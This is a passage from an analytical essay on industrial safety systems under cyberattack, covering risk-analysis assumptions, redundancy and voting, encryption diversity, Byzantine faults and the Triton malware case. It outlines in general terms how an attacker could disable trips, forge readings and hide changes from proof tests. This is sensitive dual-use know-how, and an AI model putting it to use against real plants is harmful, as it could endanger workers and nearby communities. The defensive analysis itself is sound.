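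Two of the deviations in the dam's ordinary HAZOP are a water level that reads too low and an alarm that fails to reach the operator. Either one alone leaves a safeguard in place. If the reading is wrong, a separate high-level alarm alerts the operator, and if the alarm fails, the controller still opens the gates. An attacker on the network could cause both at once. The controller would then keep the gates closed because the level looks low, the operator would have no reason to intervene, and the water would rise towards the top of the dam. The HAZOP didn't require anyone to consider this combination because the method treats causes as independent.

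The study found the same weakness in a BowTie analysis, which diagrams the barriers between an unwanted event and its causes and consequences. Barriers that appear separate on the diagram may share a network, as do redundant level sensors on the same network segment. It analysed a generic dam on paper, so it doesn't show how hard the attack would be at a real one.

The same attack on the reactor would change every factor in the earlier calculation.

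| Factor | Accidental runaway | Prepared attack |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway | once in ten years | when the attacker chooses |
| Operator fails to stop it | 0.1 | close to 1, with the alarm suppressed |
| Trip fails | 0.0044 | close to 1, with the trip disabled |
| Relief valve fails to cope | 0.1 | 0.1 or more |
| Burst vessel | once in 230,000 years | at least one attack in ten |

The relief valve is the only layer left. It has no wiring or software, which is why MITRE ATT&CK recommends mechanical devices like it. But its factor of 10 is based on an ordinary mix of fast and slow runaways. An attacker who controls both the feed and the cooling can aim for the fastest reaction, which the valve is too small to handle, without tampering with the valve.

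### Failures that hide

An attacker who disables the trip before causing a runaway has to hide the first step. According to MITRE ATT&CK, operators who detect a loss of safety may shut the process down because of strict policies on safety systems. A reactor with no fresh feed is much harder to burst, so the attack depends on defeating the assumption that the trip's failure will be revealed.

Engineers design diagnostics and proof tests around the ways parts usually break. A severed cable carries no signal, a dead sensor gives an impossible reading, and a rusted valve doesn't move when a technician operates it. Nothing conceals these faults. Frempong-Kore and colleagues contrast a failed level sensor, which sets off a signal-loss alarm, with a well-crafted false reading that looks normal to both the controller and the operator.

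A shutdown system is especially easy to alter unnoticed because it sits idle nearly all the time. If an attacker raises a reactor's trip limit from 10 bar to 14, the sensor still reads correctly, the valve and circuits still work, and the plant keeps running at 6 bar. MITRE ATT&CK notes more generally that reporting can appear fine when someone has altered the protection behind it. It also describes how attackers can overwrite the table in a controller's memory that holds the latest inputs and outputs, sometimes by using an override meant for program testing.

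A proper proof test would catch the changed limit, because the valve would stay open when the technician simulated 10 bar. When technicians find a random failure, it has been present for half the test interval on average. If an attacker changes the limit the day after a test, the change will be in place for nearly the whole interval. The test won't detect it if the attacker can restore the original limit beforehand, or write a program that recognises the test and behaves correctly during it. Overhauling the valve won't fix the problem, because the fault is in the program. To find the fault, somebody would have to compare the program with a trusted copy.

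Natural failures can also escape a test, as in the earlier example of the valve that closes but leaks inside. But the share of these failures that a test misses stays fairly stable, so engineers can measure it, put it in the formula and reduce it with a leak check, which doesn't cause valves to fail in new ways. An attacker who learns of a new test can look for a way around it, so engineers can't use the 85 per cent of natural failures that a good test finds to estimate the share of attacks it would find.

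An attacker who conceals a disabled trip still risks discovery. The longer the trip stays disabled, the more chances staff have to discover it, and a forged reading deceives only the people and devices that receive it. MITRE ATT&CK suggests comparing reported values with an independent second measurement. On the reactor, a mechanical pressure gauge bolted to the vessel would provide that measurement if somebody read it.

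### Several failures at once

The German security consultant Ralph Langner blames the way safety engineers limit their analysis. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) analysed Stuxnet, the malware that reached an Iranian nuclear facility, and called its overpressure attack a "silent hijack". In a 2017 article, Langner accepts the single failure criterion, under which no failure of one component may have an unacceptable consequence, but criticises analysts for often stopping there. When someone asks what happens if a second critical component fails too, they answer that this is beyond the assumption. They leave out combined failures as too unlikely, largely because nobody has seen one. It is logical for an attacker, however, to manipulate several components in one plot, which Langner calls coordinated malfunction.

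Ladkin's *An Example for Safety and Security* describes a plant that keeps its four turbines in separate buildings so that one disintegrating turbine can't wreck the others. But the turbines' commands and sensor data all pass through network switches of the same make and model. A flaw in the switches could let an intruder replace the commands to every turbine and destroy all four.

Langner's criticism is only partly fair to the process industry. The PFD formulas for duplicated channels count the cases in which both have failed, and LOPA is entirely about several layers failing in one accident. But these methods multiply probabilities, which makes the result for combined failures so small that in practice it can have the same effect as leaving them out. Langner also has a commercial interest, since the article ends by recommending the company's own analysis software. Even so, the reactor example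 shows that the point is sound, because an attacker would set out to create the same combination of failures that LOPA estimates to occur once in 230,000 years.

### Is nature any kinder?

Kevin Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, rejects a sharp distinction between accidents and attacks. In the discussion that Ladkin had started, Driscoll (2016) argued that for systems whose chance of failure must be around one in ten million or lower, "Murphy is indistinguishable from Satan, except for coordinated attacks against independent components." On this view, nature can produce the worst thing a human adversary could do, apart from those coordinated attacks, so a system correctly designed for safety already covers every other attack that matters for safety. If an uncoordinated attack can defeat the system, its safety claims were already false.

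The evidence for this is a collection of failures that engineers would have called impossible, described in Driscoll's slides *Murphy Was an Optimist*. In one, a simple circuit for sending messages overheated and began to oscillate. It kept producing a good signal after its controller had switched its output off, so a broken part had in effect forged a message. In another, a capacitor exploded and the fragments went through two neighbouring trays of backup electronics. Driscoll adds that a designer halfway through a career has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems, while the requirements are for ten million hours or more between failures. A designer who says a failure can't happen therefore means only that they haven't seen it in that time.

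Johnson (2016), a computing professor at the University of Glasgow, replied that coordination was only one difference. Attackers also try repeatedly and plan strategically to find weaknesses, and Murphy would have to be "very persistent and energetic" to match them. Driscoll answered that nature can be persistent too, and reported faults that divided a system three ways several times a minute by presenting different symptoms to different parts of it. Johnson accepted the point but doubted that Murphy alone would produce anything like the attacks on critical infrastructure that develop over months and draw on human and digital intelligence.

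Driscoll is right about what can happen. If a system can survive any behaviour from any one component, it makes no difference whether a crack or an intruder caused that behaviour. The reply to Johnson is weaker, because a fault that recurs several times a minute only repeats. A cracked part can't adjust its false signals according to which ones did harm, or switch to another sensor when the first has no effect. Johnson named no particular attacks in the exchange, but Johnson's argument assumes only an attacker who can learn from a failed attempt.

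The exception for coordinated attacks is also broader than it seems. The reactor's trip may fail dangerously once in a million hours, which is more often than the failures Driscoll had in mind. A burst vessel is far rarer than Driscoll's threshold, at about once in two billion hours, but the company gets this figure by multiplying the failure probabilities of the operator, the trip and the relief valve. That calculation assumes the failures are independent, which they aren't if an attacker coordinates them by disabling the trip, silencing the alarm and then starting a runaway.

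Even an attack on a single component shows a gap in the objection. The single-channel trip fails if its sensor sticks at 6 bar, and its designers accepted this because sensors seldom stick. They can't count on that rarity when an intruder can forge a steady 6 bar reading.

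## Redundancy and voting against an attacker

If an intruder can defeat the reactor's trip by forging one steady reading of 6 bar, the obvious remedy is to add a second channel. Against random failures, this cuts the PFD from 0.0044 to 0.00024 if the channels fail independently. How much it hinders an attacker depends on what the two channels have in common and how many of them the attacker must compromise.

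### Copies, designs and failures

Engineers call two channels independent for three different reasons. The channels may be separate copies, each with its own cabinet, cable and power supply. They may have different designs, such as an electronic pressure sensor in one and a mechanical pressure switch in the other. Or their failures may be statistically independent, meaning that knowing one channel has failed doesn't change the probability that the other has failed. Only statistical independence lets an engineer multiply the channels' PFDs, so that two channels with a PFD of 0.001 each make a pair with a PFD of one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, find the same confusion between these meanings in early writing on fault-tolerant software, when researchers hoped that "independent" teams would write "independent" programs that would then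 fail "independently".

Separate copies work well against damage in one place, such as a fire in a cabinet, but their value against an attacker depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which sit at the top of its address system and can keep the internet running as long as one of them works. Wrecking all 13 buildings takes about 13 times the effort of wrecking one, and so does guessing 13 separate, well-chosen passwords. But an attacker who discovers a defect that opens a back door in every server needs hardly more effort to attack 13 than one. And if corrupting a single server is enough to subvert the whole set, each extra server makes the system more vulnerable by giving the attacker another way in.

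The beta factor (β), the share of failures that reach both channels, is meaningful only for a fairly stable mix of causes, such as corrosion, miscalibration and occasional lightning strikes. It can't describe attacks, because an attacker chooses the cause. If both of the reactor's channels run the same controller software and an intruder knows a flaw in it, every attack through that flaw can reach both channels, so the shared fraction is close to 100 per cent. For an intruder who has to open a cabinet and rewire one channel by hand, it is close to zero. Averaging the two figures would be pointless, since an intruder who knows the software flaw has no reason to rewire anything. Analysts also lower β when the channels are in different rooms, but this doesn't protect against a flaw in the software that both run.

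The usual defence against shared flaws is to use different designs. In the best-known software test of this idea, in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write the same missile-defence program without consulting one another, then ran every version on a million random inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Systems that took a 2oo3 vote among three versions were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, although some were less reliable than some single versions.

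Eckhardt and Lee had proposed the year before that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so programmers who work separately still make mistakes on the same ones. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this model with an invented example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58 per cent of demands, and two programs from teams that had no contact fail together on 0.37 per cent. Multiplying the two programs' failure rates, as if they failed independently, would give 0.0034 per cent, which is more than a hundred times too low.

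In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. They traced many of the shared failures to places where the specification is hard or ambiguous. Voting helped here too, cutting the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

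All these figures come from random inputs. A group that fails on a hundred inputs in a million is very reliable when inputs arrive at random, but an attacker who can choose the inputs needs to find only one of the hundred and can then reuse it every time. The other 5,452 groups are therefore the concern, because each has at least one input that defeats the vote.

Diversity can also make it harder to catch mistakes in the requirements. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing reasoned that keeping the versions apart would restrict the communication through which software and system engineers catch such mistakes.

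### How many channels an attacker needs

Suppose now that the channels share nothing, and that the attacker must take over each one separately. The number needed depends on the voting arrangement. During a real demand, every channel that the attacker doesn't hold will call for a trip. To block a MooN vote, the attacker must leave at most M − 1 such channels, and so must hold at least N − M + 1. To forge a trip when nothing is wrong, the attacker must hold at least M channels.

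| Arrangement | Channels needed to suppress a trip | Channels needed to forge a trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 | 1 |
| 1oo2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2oo2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2oo3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1oo3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3oo5 | 3 | 3 |

The two numbers in each row always add up to N + 1, so with a fixed number of channels, a designer can make suppression harder only by making forgery easier. An attacker must control both channels of a 1oo2 pair to suppress a trip, but only one to shut the plant down with a false trip. The reverse is true of a 2oo2 pair. If both attacks are to require k channels, the system needs 2k − 1 channels, so 2oo3 is the smallest arrangement in which a single compromised channel can neither suppress a trip nor forge one.

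The table does not show that suppression is easier on 2oo3 than on 1oo2, though both require two compromised channels. The attacker must compromise both channels of a 1oo2 pair but can choose any two of the three on 2oo3. If each channel is compromised independently with probability p, the chance of suppression is p² for 1oo2 and 3p² − 2p³ for 2oo3, or 0.01 and 0.028 when p is 0.1. At the same p, however, the chance of a forged trip is 0.19 for 1oo2 and only 0.028 for 2oo3. An operator more concerned about an explosion than a lost day's production might reasonably prefer the 1oo2 pair, though a false trip is not always harmless.

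An attacker who controls fewer channels than the table requires can still do damage by waiting for others to fail by accident. Suppose an intruder permanently stops one channel from voting to trip in a 2oo3 version of the reactor trip, which has a PFD of 0.00029. The trip still needs two votes, so both remaining channels must now work. The PFD rises to about 0.0085, nearly thirty times the original and worse than the 0.0044 of a single-channel trip. Comparing the three readings wouldn't necessarily expose the intruder, because the forged reading is about 6 bar, as all three should be in normal running.

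The count also applies only to the part of the system that votes. Three sensors that feed one controller protect against false readings, but an intruder who alters the controller doesn't need to tamper with any of the sensors. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018) gives the example of a car airbag that inflates only when several signals agree, and points out that an attacker may tamper with the voter. Replicating the controller helps against an intruder only if a single change can't alter every copy. The controllers that the Triton malware targeted had three processors, all running the same program.

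### Attacks that get past both defences

Real channels are usually partly separate and partly alike, and Littlewood and Strigini offer a way to describe such cases. Their example is a pair of intrusion detection systems, which are programs that watch a network for hostile activity, but their algebra works for any two defences that an attack has to get past.

Let x stand for one particular attack, described in full detail, and P(x) for the probability that the next attack is of that kind. Let a(x) and b(x) be the chances that the two defences fail against it. Averaged over all attacks, the defences fail with probabilities A and B. Then:

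P(both fail) = Σ P(x) a(x) b(x) = A × B + cov(a, b)

An analyst who assumed independence would get the product A × B. The covariance corrects for whether the two defences tend to be weak against the same attacks. It is positive if they do, negative if each tends to be strong where the other is weak, and zero if there is neither tendency.

We consider two kinds of attack on the reactor, one over the network and one on the wiring, and assume for now that they are equally common. The first defence fails against 18 per cent of network attacks and 2 per cent of wiring attacks, so it fails 10 per cent of the time on average. Each of the three candidates for the second defence also fails 10 per cent of the time on average.

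| Second defence fails against | Both fail, network attack | Both fail, wiring attack | Both fail, even mix | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% of network, 2% of wiring | 0.0324 | 0.0004 | 0.0164 | +0.0064 |
| 10% of each | 0.0180 | 0.0020 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 2% of network, 18% of wiring | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | −0.0064 |

The three candidates have the same average performance, but the pair with opposite weaknesses lets through less than a quarter as many attacks as the pair with matching weaknesses. It also lets through fewer than it would if its two members failed independently.

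The even mix is an assumption about the attacker, who can change it. An attacker who uses only the network, and not the wiring, nearly doubles the chance of success against the matching pair, from 0.0164 to 0.0324. The chance also rises, from 0.0100 to 0.0180, against the pair with zero covariance, which an analyst would have called independent. Against the pair with opposite weaknesses, it stays at 0.0036 whatever mix the attacker chooses. Negative covariance can therefore also remove the benefit of choosing the mix, which the equation alone doesn't show. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that attackers control the mix, and they want testers to report a defence's performance against each category of attack instead of one average.

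Littlewood and Strigini distinguish several ways to try to lower the covariance. Designers can keep the defences separate, which at best reduces it to zero. They can force the designs to differ, for instance by requiring different algorithms, in the hope that the weaknesses will differ too. Or, if they know which attacks get past one defence, they can choose another that is especially strong against those attacks. Littlewood and Strigini call this tailored diversity, and it is the only one of these methods that targets particular weaknesses. In the reactor, a second electronic sensor from another maker would be forced diversity. A mechanical pressure switch wired straight to the valve would be tailored diversity against network attacks, because it has no network connection, but someone with a spanner could still disable it.

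The equation assumes that the two defences are independent against any one fully described attack. This is plausible for two detectors on separate computers that both examine the same traffic, but less plausible when an attacker breaks one defence and learns from it how to break the other. Littlewood and Strigini also say that the functions a(x) and b(x) cannot be known in full detail, so in practice an engineer works with rough estimates for a few broad types of attack.

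### Separate keys and separate suppliers

The benefit of diversity can be described more exactly for one kind of system. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, modelled an industrial motor controller based on a Siemens case. Three sensors measure the motor's position and send their readings over three cables to the controller, which takes a 2oo3 vote. The controller's commands return the same way. Each channel encrypts its messages with a key that the manufacturer builds into the hardware and never changes. An attacker can briefly tap the cables, record messages, spend months or years looking for the keys, and then return to inject false messages. An attacker who finds two of the keys can outvote the third channel.

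Modern encryption is too strong for anyone to try every possible key. The model therefore supposes that the attacker has found some weakness that shrinks the search to T possible keys, all equally likely. If all three channels share a key, an attacker who can afford t attempts finds it with probability t/T. If the keys differ, the attacker's best plan is to work on one channel until its key turns up, then spend whatever attempts are left on another. (Each wrong guess narrows the search on that channel, so switching early wastes effort.) Adding up the chances that the first key turns up at each possible attempt, and the second within the attempts that remain, gives:

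chance of finding two keys ≈ ½ (t/T)²

To reach a chance of success p, the attacker needs pT attempts against a shared key but √(2p) × T against separate keys. Separate keys therefore multiply the effort by √(2/p), which is about three for a 20 per cent chance of success and ten for a 2 per cent chance. They help most against an attacker who is willing to accept a low chance of success, as someone might for a valuable target. An attacker who can search the whole key space twice is certain to succeed, and separate keys only double that attacker's work. Gashi and colleagues conclude that separate keys add a lot to encryption that is already fairly strong but very little to weak encryption.

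The formula resembles the one for accidental failures, in which two of three channels fail with a probability of about 3p². The factor here is a half instead of three because the attacker must divide their effort among the channels, whereas corrosion works on all three at once. This is a rare case in which an attack is easier to withstand than accidental failure, but it depends on the attacker having to spend separate effort on each channel.

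Separate keys don't help if the encryption product has a fatal flaw that the attacker knows about and the designer doesn't, perhaps because someone planted it in the factory. In the model, a share q of the products on the market is flawed, and the designer can't tell which, so picks at random. If all three channels use the same product, the chance that the attacker can control the vote is q. With two products the chance is still q, because one of them has to go into two channels, and a flaw in that one gives the attacker a majority. With three products, the attacker needs at least two to be flawed, and the chance of that is about 3q² − 2q³ for a large market.

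Diversity also makes it more likely that the attacker can read the plant's data, since a flaw in any of the products exposes at least one channel. With one product in ten flawed, the figures are:

| Different products in the three channels | Attacker can control the vote | Attacker can read at least one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.271 |

So three products cut the risk of sabotage by more than two thirds and nearly triple the risk of a leak. When flawed products are rare, Gashi and colleagues find this trade-off worthwhile if the loss from a successful sabotage would be more than twice the loss from a leak. The threshold rises as flaws become more common. If there are only seven products and three are flawed, the loss from sabotage must be eight times as large. Once half the products on the market are flawed, diversity doesn't reduce the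 risk of sabotage. For a controller whose failure could kill someone, sabotage will usually be the far larger loss, but a leak can also affect safety if the stolen readings help the attacker plan. Separate keys within one product don't involve this trade-off, because an attacker looking for any one key still has the same chance of finding it.

These results apply to a shutdown system more easily than the motor example might suggest. Gashi and colleagues point out that in a 1-out-of-n protection system the attacker must breach all n channels to prevent a shutdown but only one to cause a false shutdown, which agrees with the table of voting arrangements. If a plant uses two makes of sensor in a 2oo3 vote, the second make gives no protection against a secret flaw in the make installed twice. Using one sensor of each make in a 1oo2 pair would reduce the chance of a suppressed trip from q to about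 q².

The formulas depend on strong assumptions. The manufacturer assigns the keys at random and independently, finding one key doesn't help the attacker find the next, and the attacker can tell when a key is right. The products appear equally good, and the designer chooses among them at random. Gashi and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in different products may not be independent over time, since researchers who discover one may then look for similar ones in other products. They also leave out attacks on the voter. In effect, the model assumes independence where the designer controls it, through the choice of keys and products, and shows how much that independence helps.

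### Byzantine faults

So far, each compromised channel has sent the same vote to every part of the system, but a channel can also send different values to different parts. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave this kind of failure its name. In the paper's example, generals camped around a city must agree on whether to attack, and they can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals are traitors. The loyal generals must all follow the same plan, which must be the commander's if the commander is loyal.

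Three generals can't guarantee that the loyal ones will follow the same plan if one of the three may be a traitor. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant reports an order to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying, or the commander is the traitor and sent them different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases and so must act the same way in both. That means attacking, because a loyal commander's order must be obeyed. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey the order to retreat. If the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant therefore attacks while the other retreats.

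In a plant, the commander might be a pressure sensor and the lieutenants two controllers. If a faulty sensor sends 12 bar to one controller and 6 bar to the other, they can't agree, and exchanging readings doesn't reveal whether the sensor or the other controller is at fault. This can happen without malice. Lamport and colleagues mention a weak signal on a shared wire, which some receivers read as a 1 and others as a 0. Driscoll saw faults of this type divide a system three ways.

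A fourth participant solves the problem. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what order it received, and each then follows the majority of the three versions it holds. If one lieutenant is a traitor, the two loyal ones each hold two true copies and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three versions, so they reach the same decision. If there is no majority, they use a default, which is retreat in the paper and would presumably be a trip in a shutdown system.

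Withstanding f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals when messages are unsigned. The proof reduces every larger case to the case of three. If some method let 3f generals withstand f traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the part of f generals. One traitor among the three would control only f parts, so the method would work for three generals with one traitor, which is impossible. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved the bound in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Until then, according to a note on that paper's web page, people generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one fault.

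The stricter bound applies when several controllers must agree among themselves. The voting table, in which a 2oo3 arrangement withstands one compromised channel, assumes a single voter, which can't receive two versions of the same signal. For a trip that closes one valve, a disagreement between controllers may do little harm. If one of three sensors is compromised, it can split the controllers only when the other two readings lie on opposite sides of the limit, and then either decision is defensible. Agreement matters more when separate controllers each carry out part of a shutdown. If two controllers each control the feed of a different liquid to the reactor, a split could stop one liquid and let the other keep flowing.

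Reaching agreement is much easier if no one can forge a loyal general's signature. A lieutenant who holds two conflicting orders, both signed by the commander, then knows that the commander is a traitor. Lamport and colleagues show that with such signatures the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. However, a majority vote among redundant units still needs more honest units than dishonest ones.

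The voting method is the same for random faults and intelligent attackers, but the signatures it needs are different. Against random malfunctions, "The Byzantine Generals Problem" suggests multiplying the message by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after dividing by a power of two, because a broken processor is very unlikely to produce the right answer by accident. Against "malicious intelligence", designing the signature becomes a problem in cryptography. An opponent who saw one message with its signature might work out the secret number with simple arithmetic, so the scheme that is adequate for broken hardware gives little protection against an intruder.

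### Where the limit on traitors comes from

The theorem guarantees agreement if at most f participants are faulty, but it does not establish that this limit holds. Within the limit, the faulty parts may behave in any way an attacker chooses, and may even act together, which makes the result much stronger than a PFD formula. But someone still has to justify setting f to 1 rather than 4, and the usual justification is that several parts are unlikely to fail together.

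Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, make this objection to the protocols that keep groups of computers in agreement. They argue that a fixed limit on faults implicitly treats the faults as independent, while real ones cluster around software updates and newly discovered vulnerabilities, and attacks often compromise a whole class of machines. Assuming independent faults for simplicity, they calculate that if each machine has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, a group of four that tolerates one traitor works correctly 99.94 per cent of the time.

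If their example also includes a 1 per cent chance that an attacker knows a flaw common to all the machines, the chance that the group of four breaks down rises from 0.06 per cent to about 1.06 per cent. Expanding to seven machines, which can tolerate two traitors, reduces the part due to separate faults to about 0.003 per cent but leaves the total at about 1 per cent. The shared cause dominates the total, as it does in the beta-factor formulas.

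*MIRROR* (2026), which describes a way to protect messages between AI agents by sending them over several routes, recommends sorting the routes into groups that would fail together and counting the groups instead of the routes. Two internet providers that resell the same underlying network count as one group. By the same method, Ladkin's four turbines would count as one group for any attack on their network switches, because the switches are all the same model, even though the turbines are in separate buildings. *MIRROR* says of its own proposal, "This restates the assumption; it does not remove it." Two groups that share a dependency nobody knows about would still be counted separately.

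Sorting a shutdown system this way at least gives engineers something definite to look for. Three pressure sensors form one group if a single maintenance laptop can recalibrate all of them, even if they are different makes with separate cables and keys. An intruder who controls the laptop controls all three votes, so against that intruder f is 3, not 1.

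## The Triton attack as a test of the premises

In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant took over an engineering workstation that could reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They loaded malware that investigators named Triton, Trisis or HatMan, and the plant shut down twice. According to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, no earlier publicly known malware had targeted a safety instrumented system. The case is therefore a rare chance to compare the five premises with what a real attacker did.

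Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) and a 2019 investigation by the energy news outlet E&E News identify the plant as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea. But Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) write in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* that nobody has confidently identified the victim.

### What the controller was built to withstand

The plant used Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric. The model involved went on sale in 2001, and the plant installed it in 2007, according to Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*. A Triconex technical report hosted by the US nuclear regulator covers component ageing and the controllers' resistance to electrical surges and static discharge.

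Each controller contains three processor modules that run the same logic and use 2oo3 voting on every output in every cycle. If one module disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service. Dragos explains that this design stops a brief electrical disturbance or a flipped bit in one module from causing a wrong safety decision.

Engineers change the controller's program from a workstation over a network. A physical key on the controller blocks program changes in the "run" position and allows them in the "program" position.

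### Two shutdowns

By May 2017, the intruders had entered the company's office network through a badly configured firewall. Late that month, they used stolen administrator credentials to reach a control system workstation that was also connected to the safety controllers.

On 2 June the attackers put an early version of Triton on one controller. According to *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, a Dark Reading article that summarises the US criminal charges, the safety system detected the code and shut the refinery down within minutes. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site, then took it to their laboratory, and found nothing very unusual. They blamed the shutdown on a mechanical failure, and the refinery restarted after a week.

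The intruders tried again with a new version on Friday 4 August, and within hours it had copied itself to other controllers. That evening, six controllers protecting the burners and sulphur recovery units shut down the plant. A failure in this equipment could cause an explosion or release hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas. E&E News reports that engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens. The shutdown lasted ten days and cost about $938,000 in revenue, by Idaho National Laboratory's estimate.

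Julian Gutmanis, who helped lead the first investigation, describes it in Jack Rhysider's podcast *Darknet Diaries*. When the responders arrived a couple of weeks after the trip, managers had already decided to restart the plant because leaving it idle was so expensive. The responders traced the program changes to the workstation and copied its contents. When they looked at the machine again, somebody had deleted the attack tools.

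### Which protections held

The intruders had to get past several protections before they reached the processors' vote.

| Protection | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Network separation | Keep outsiders away from the safety controllers | Intruders crossed from the office network through the control system |
| Key switch | Block program changes in normal running | Staff had left it in the "program" position |
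| Key alarm | Warn operators about the key's position | Operators cleared the alarm every day |
| Firmware check | Detect changes to the controller's built-in software | The malware included a means of disabling it |
| Comparison of processors | Detect a processor that differs from the others | It found a mismatch, and the plant tripped |

The key's position mattered most. Dragos writes that the intruders could not have made arbitrary changes to the logic if the key had been in the "run" position. According to one passage in the Idaho account, the intruders set the key themselves, but the other accounts agree that the plant had left controllers in "program" mode. Rhysider attributes the lapse to the walk from the control room to the controllers, which took about ten minutes.

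This lapse barely changes the PFD, because random hardware failures don't reprogram the controller. In *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* (2019), StJohn-Green and Wetherill, two British safety and security engineers, list the assumptions behind ordinary reliability models, including that the people who interact with the system are honest and well-intentioned. If they are, leaving the key in the wrong position is poor practice but mostly harmless.

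The key would also have been of little use once the malware was installed. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, found that the controller would then carry out the intruders' commands whatever the key's position. Dragos initially reported that Triton exploited no real flaw in the product, but CISA's fuller analysis found that it did.

### The premises at the plant

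A promotional clip in Rhysider's podcast credits Triconex systems with more than 600 million hours without a failure on demand. If that means no dangerous failures in 600 million hours, the record would support a rate of about two per billion hours at the 70 per cent confidence that IEC 61511 requires. At that rate, a group of six controllers would have a dangerous failure about once in 9,500 years. The intruders got their code into six within hours. The steady-rate premise failed here because the record, though it may be accurate, comes from years in which, as far as anyone knows, nobody was attacking these controllers.

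The layers were not independent, because the workstation had access to both the safety system and the control system. The intruders used stolen credentials to exploit this link, which is the kind that Tantawy and colleagues added to the LOPA calculation. According to Control Engineering, they breached the control system too, even though it came from a different manufacturer.

The attack did not test demand independence, because no dangerous condition arose while the malware was in place. But the intruders did choose when to work. Marina Krotofil, who analysed the malware for the security company FireEye, points out in the podcast that they worked at weekends and late in the day, when few staff were present. With access to both systems, they could also have disabled the trip and then created the demand.

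The June shutdown is the clearest evidence about revealed failure, the premise that tests find faults and repairs correct them. The controller's diagnostics found the problem within minutes, which is better than the PFD formula requires, since it could otherwise have gone unnoticed until a yearly proof test. But the specialists then looked for a broken part, and the controller passed their tests. The plant restarted, and the intruders kept their access for two more months. Triton existed only in the controller's working memory and would be lost on a full restart, so removing the controller for examination may have erased any evidence.

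In August, after other kinds of tests had been less successful, the responders compared the program running on the controllers with the engineers' own copy and found discrepancies in the inputs and outputs.

### Did triple redundancy help or hinder the intruders?

Having to control two of the three channels added no separate barrier, because their processors were designed to run the same program and accepted it from the same workstation. The intruders needed no second password or flaw for the second processor. The six controllers were hardly more independent, since they shared a network and had all been left open to program changes.

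Yet the redundancy exposed the intruders. ITPro's *TRITON malware threatens industrial machinery with physical damage* quotes FireEye's investigators, who found that the controllers shut down when application code "between redundant processing units failed a validation check". After a flipped bit, the controllers would have dropped the odd processor and carried on, but this mismatch made them stop the plant. A controller with a single processor would have had no second copy to compare, and the malware might have stayed in place much longer.

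The redundancy did hinder the intruders, because they had to change several copies consistently while the controller was running. This differs from the effect the voting arithmetic describes, since the redundancy did not increase the number of things they had to break into. The check detects disagreement between the three processors, which a random fault nearly always produces because it rarely affects all three in the same way at once. An intruder produces disagreement only by making a mistake, so the check would have found nothing wrong if all three processors had held the same malicious code.

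### Two readings of the shutdown

Gary Williams, a director at Schneider Electric, told Control Engineering that the controller reacted as intended, detecting the anomaly and bringing the plant to a safe state. Dragos similarly writes that a breach of a safety system's security need not endanger anyone as long as the system fails safe.

The other reading is that the attackers made a mistake. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. FireEye judged with moderate confidence that the shutdown was inadvertent, and sources told E&E News that the intruders had meant to keep their access and wait. A later attacker could correct the bugs. ICS-CERT saw no reason to think that the malware's creators hadn't already done so in the first US government analysis, *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan*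 (2017). CISA then removed the known bugs from a copy of the malware and showed in testing that this copy could run arbitrary code on a controller.

Both readings are correct about the events of 4 August. The controllers stopped the plant, and they did so because the malware was faulty. Schneider's reading also has some support because the attackers failed twice, the second time with a revised version of the malware. A controller designed to stop whenever it finds an inconsistency will shut down in response to many of an intruder's mistakes, and these intruders found it hard to avoid mistakes.

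The second reading is more useful for predicting the next attack, though. A controller's chance of catching a flipped bit is much the same every year, but its chance of catching Triton depended on the quality of the attackers' programming, which they were trying to improve. The FBI reports that after the August shutdown the attackers broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded. CISA's test removes the main reason for thinking that the controllers would have stopped an explosion at a working refinery, although it does not prove that a corrected version of Triton would have caused one.

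Schneider Electric fixed the flaw in a new version of the controller in June 2018. In 2022 the FBI warned that plants were still using older versions.

### What the attackers wanted

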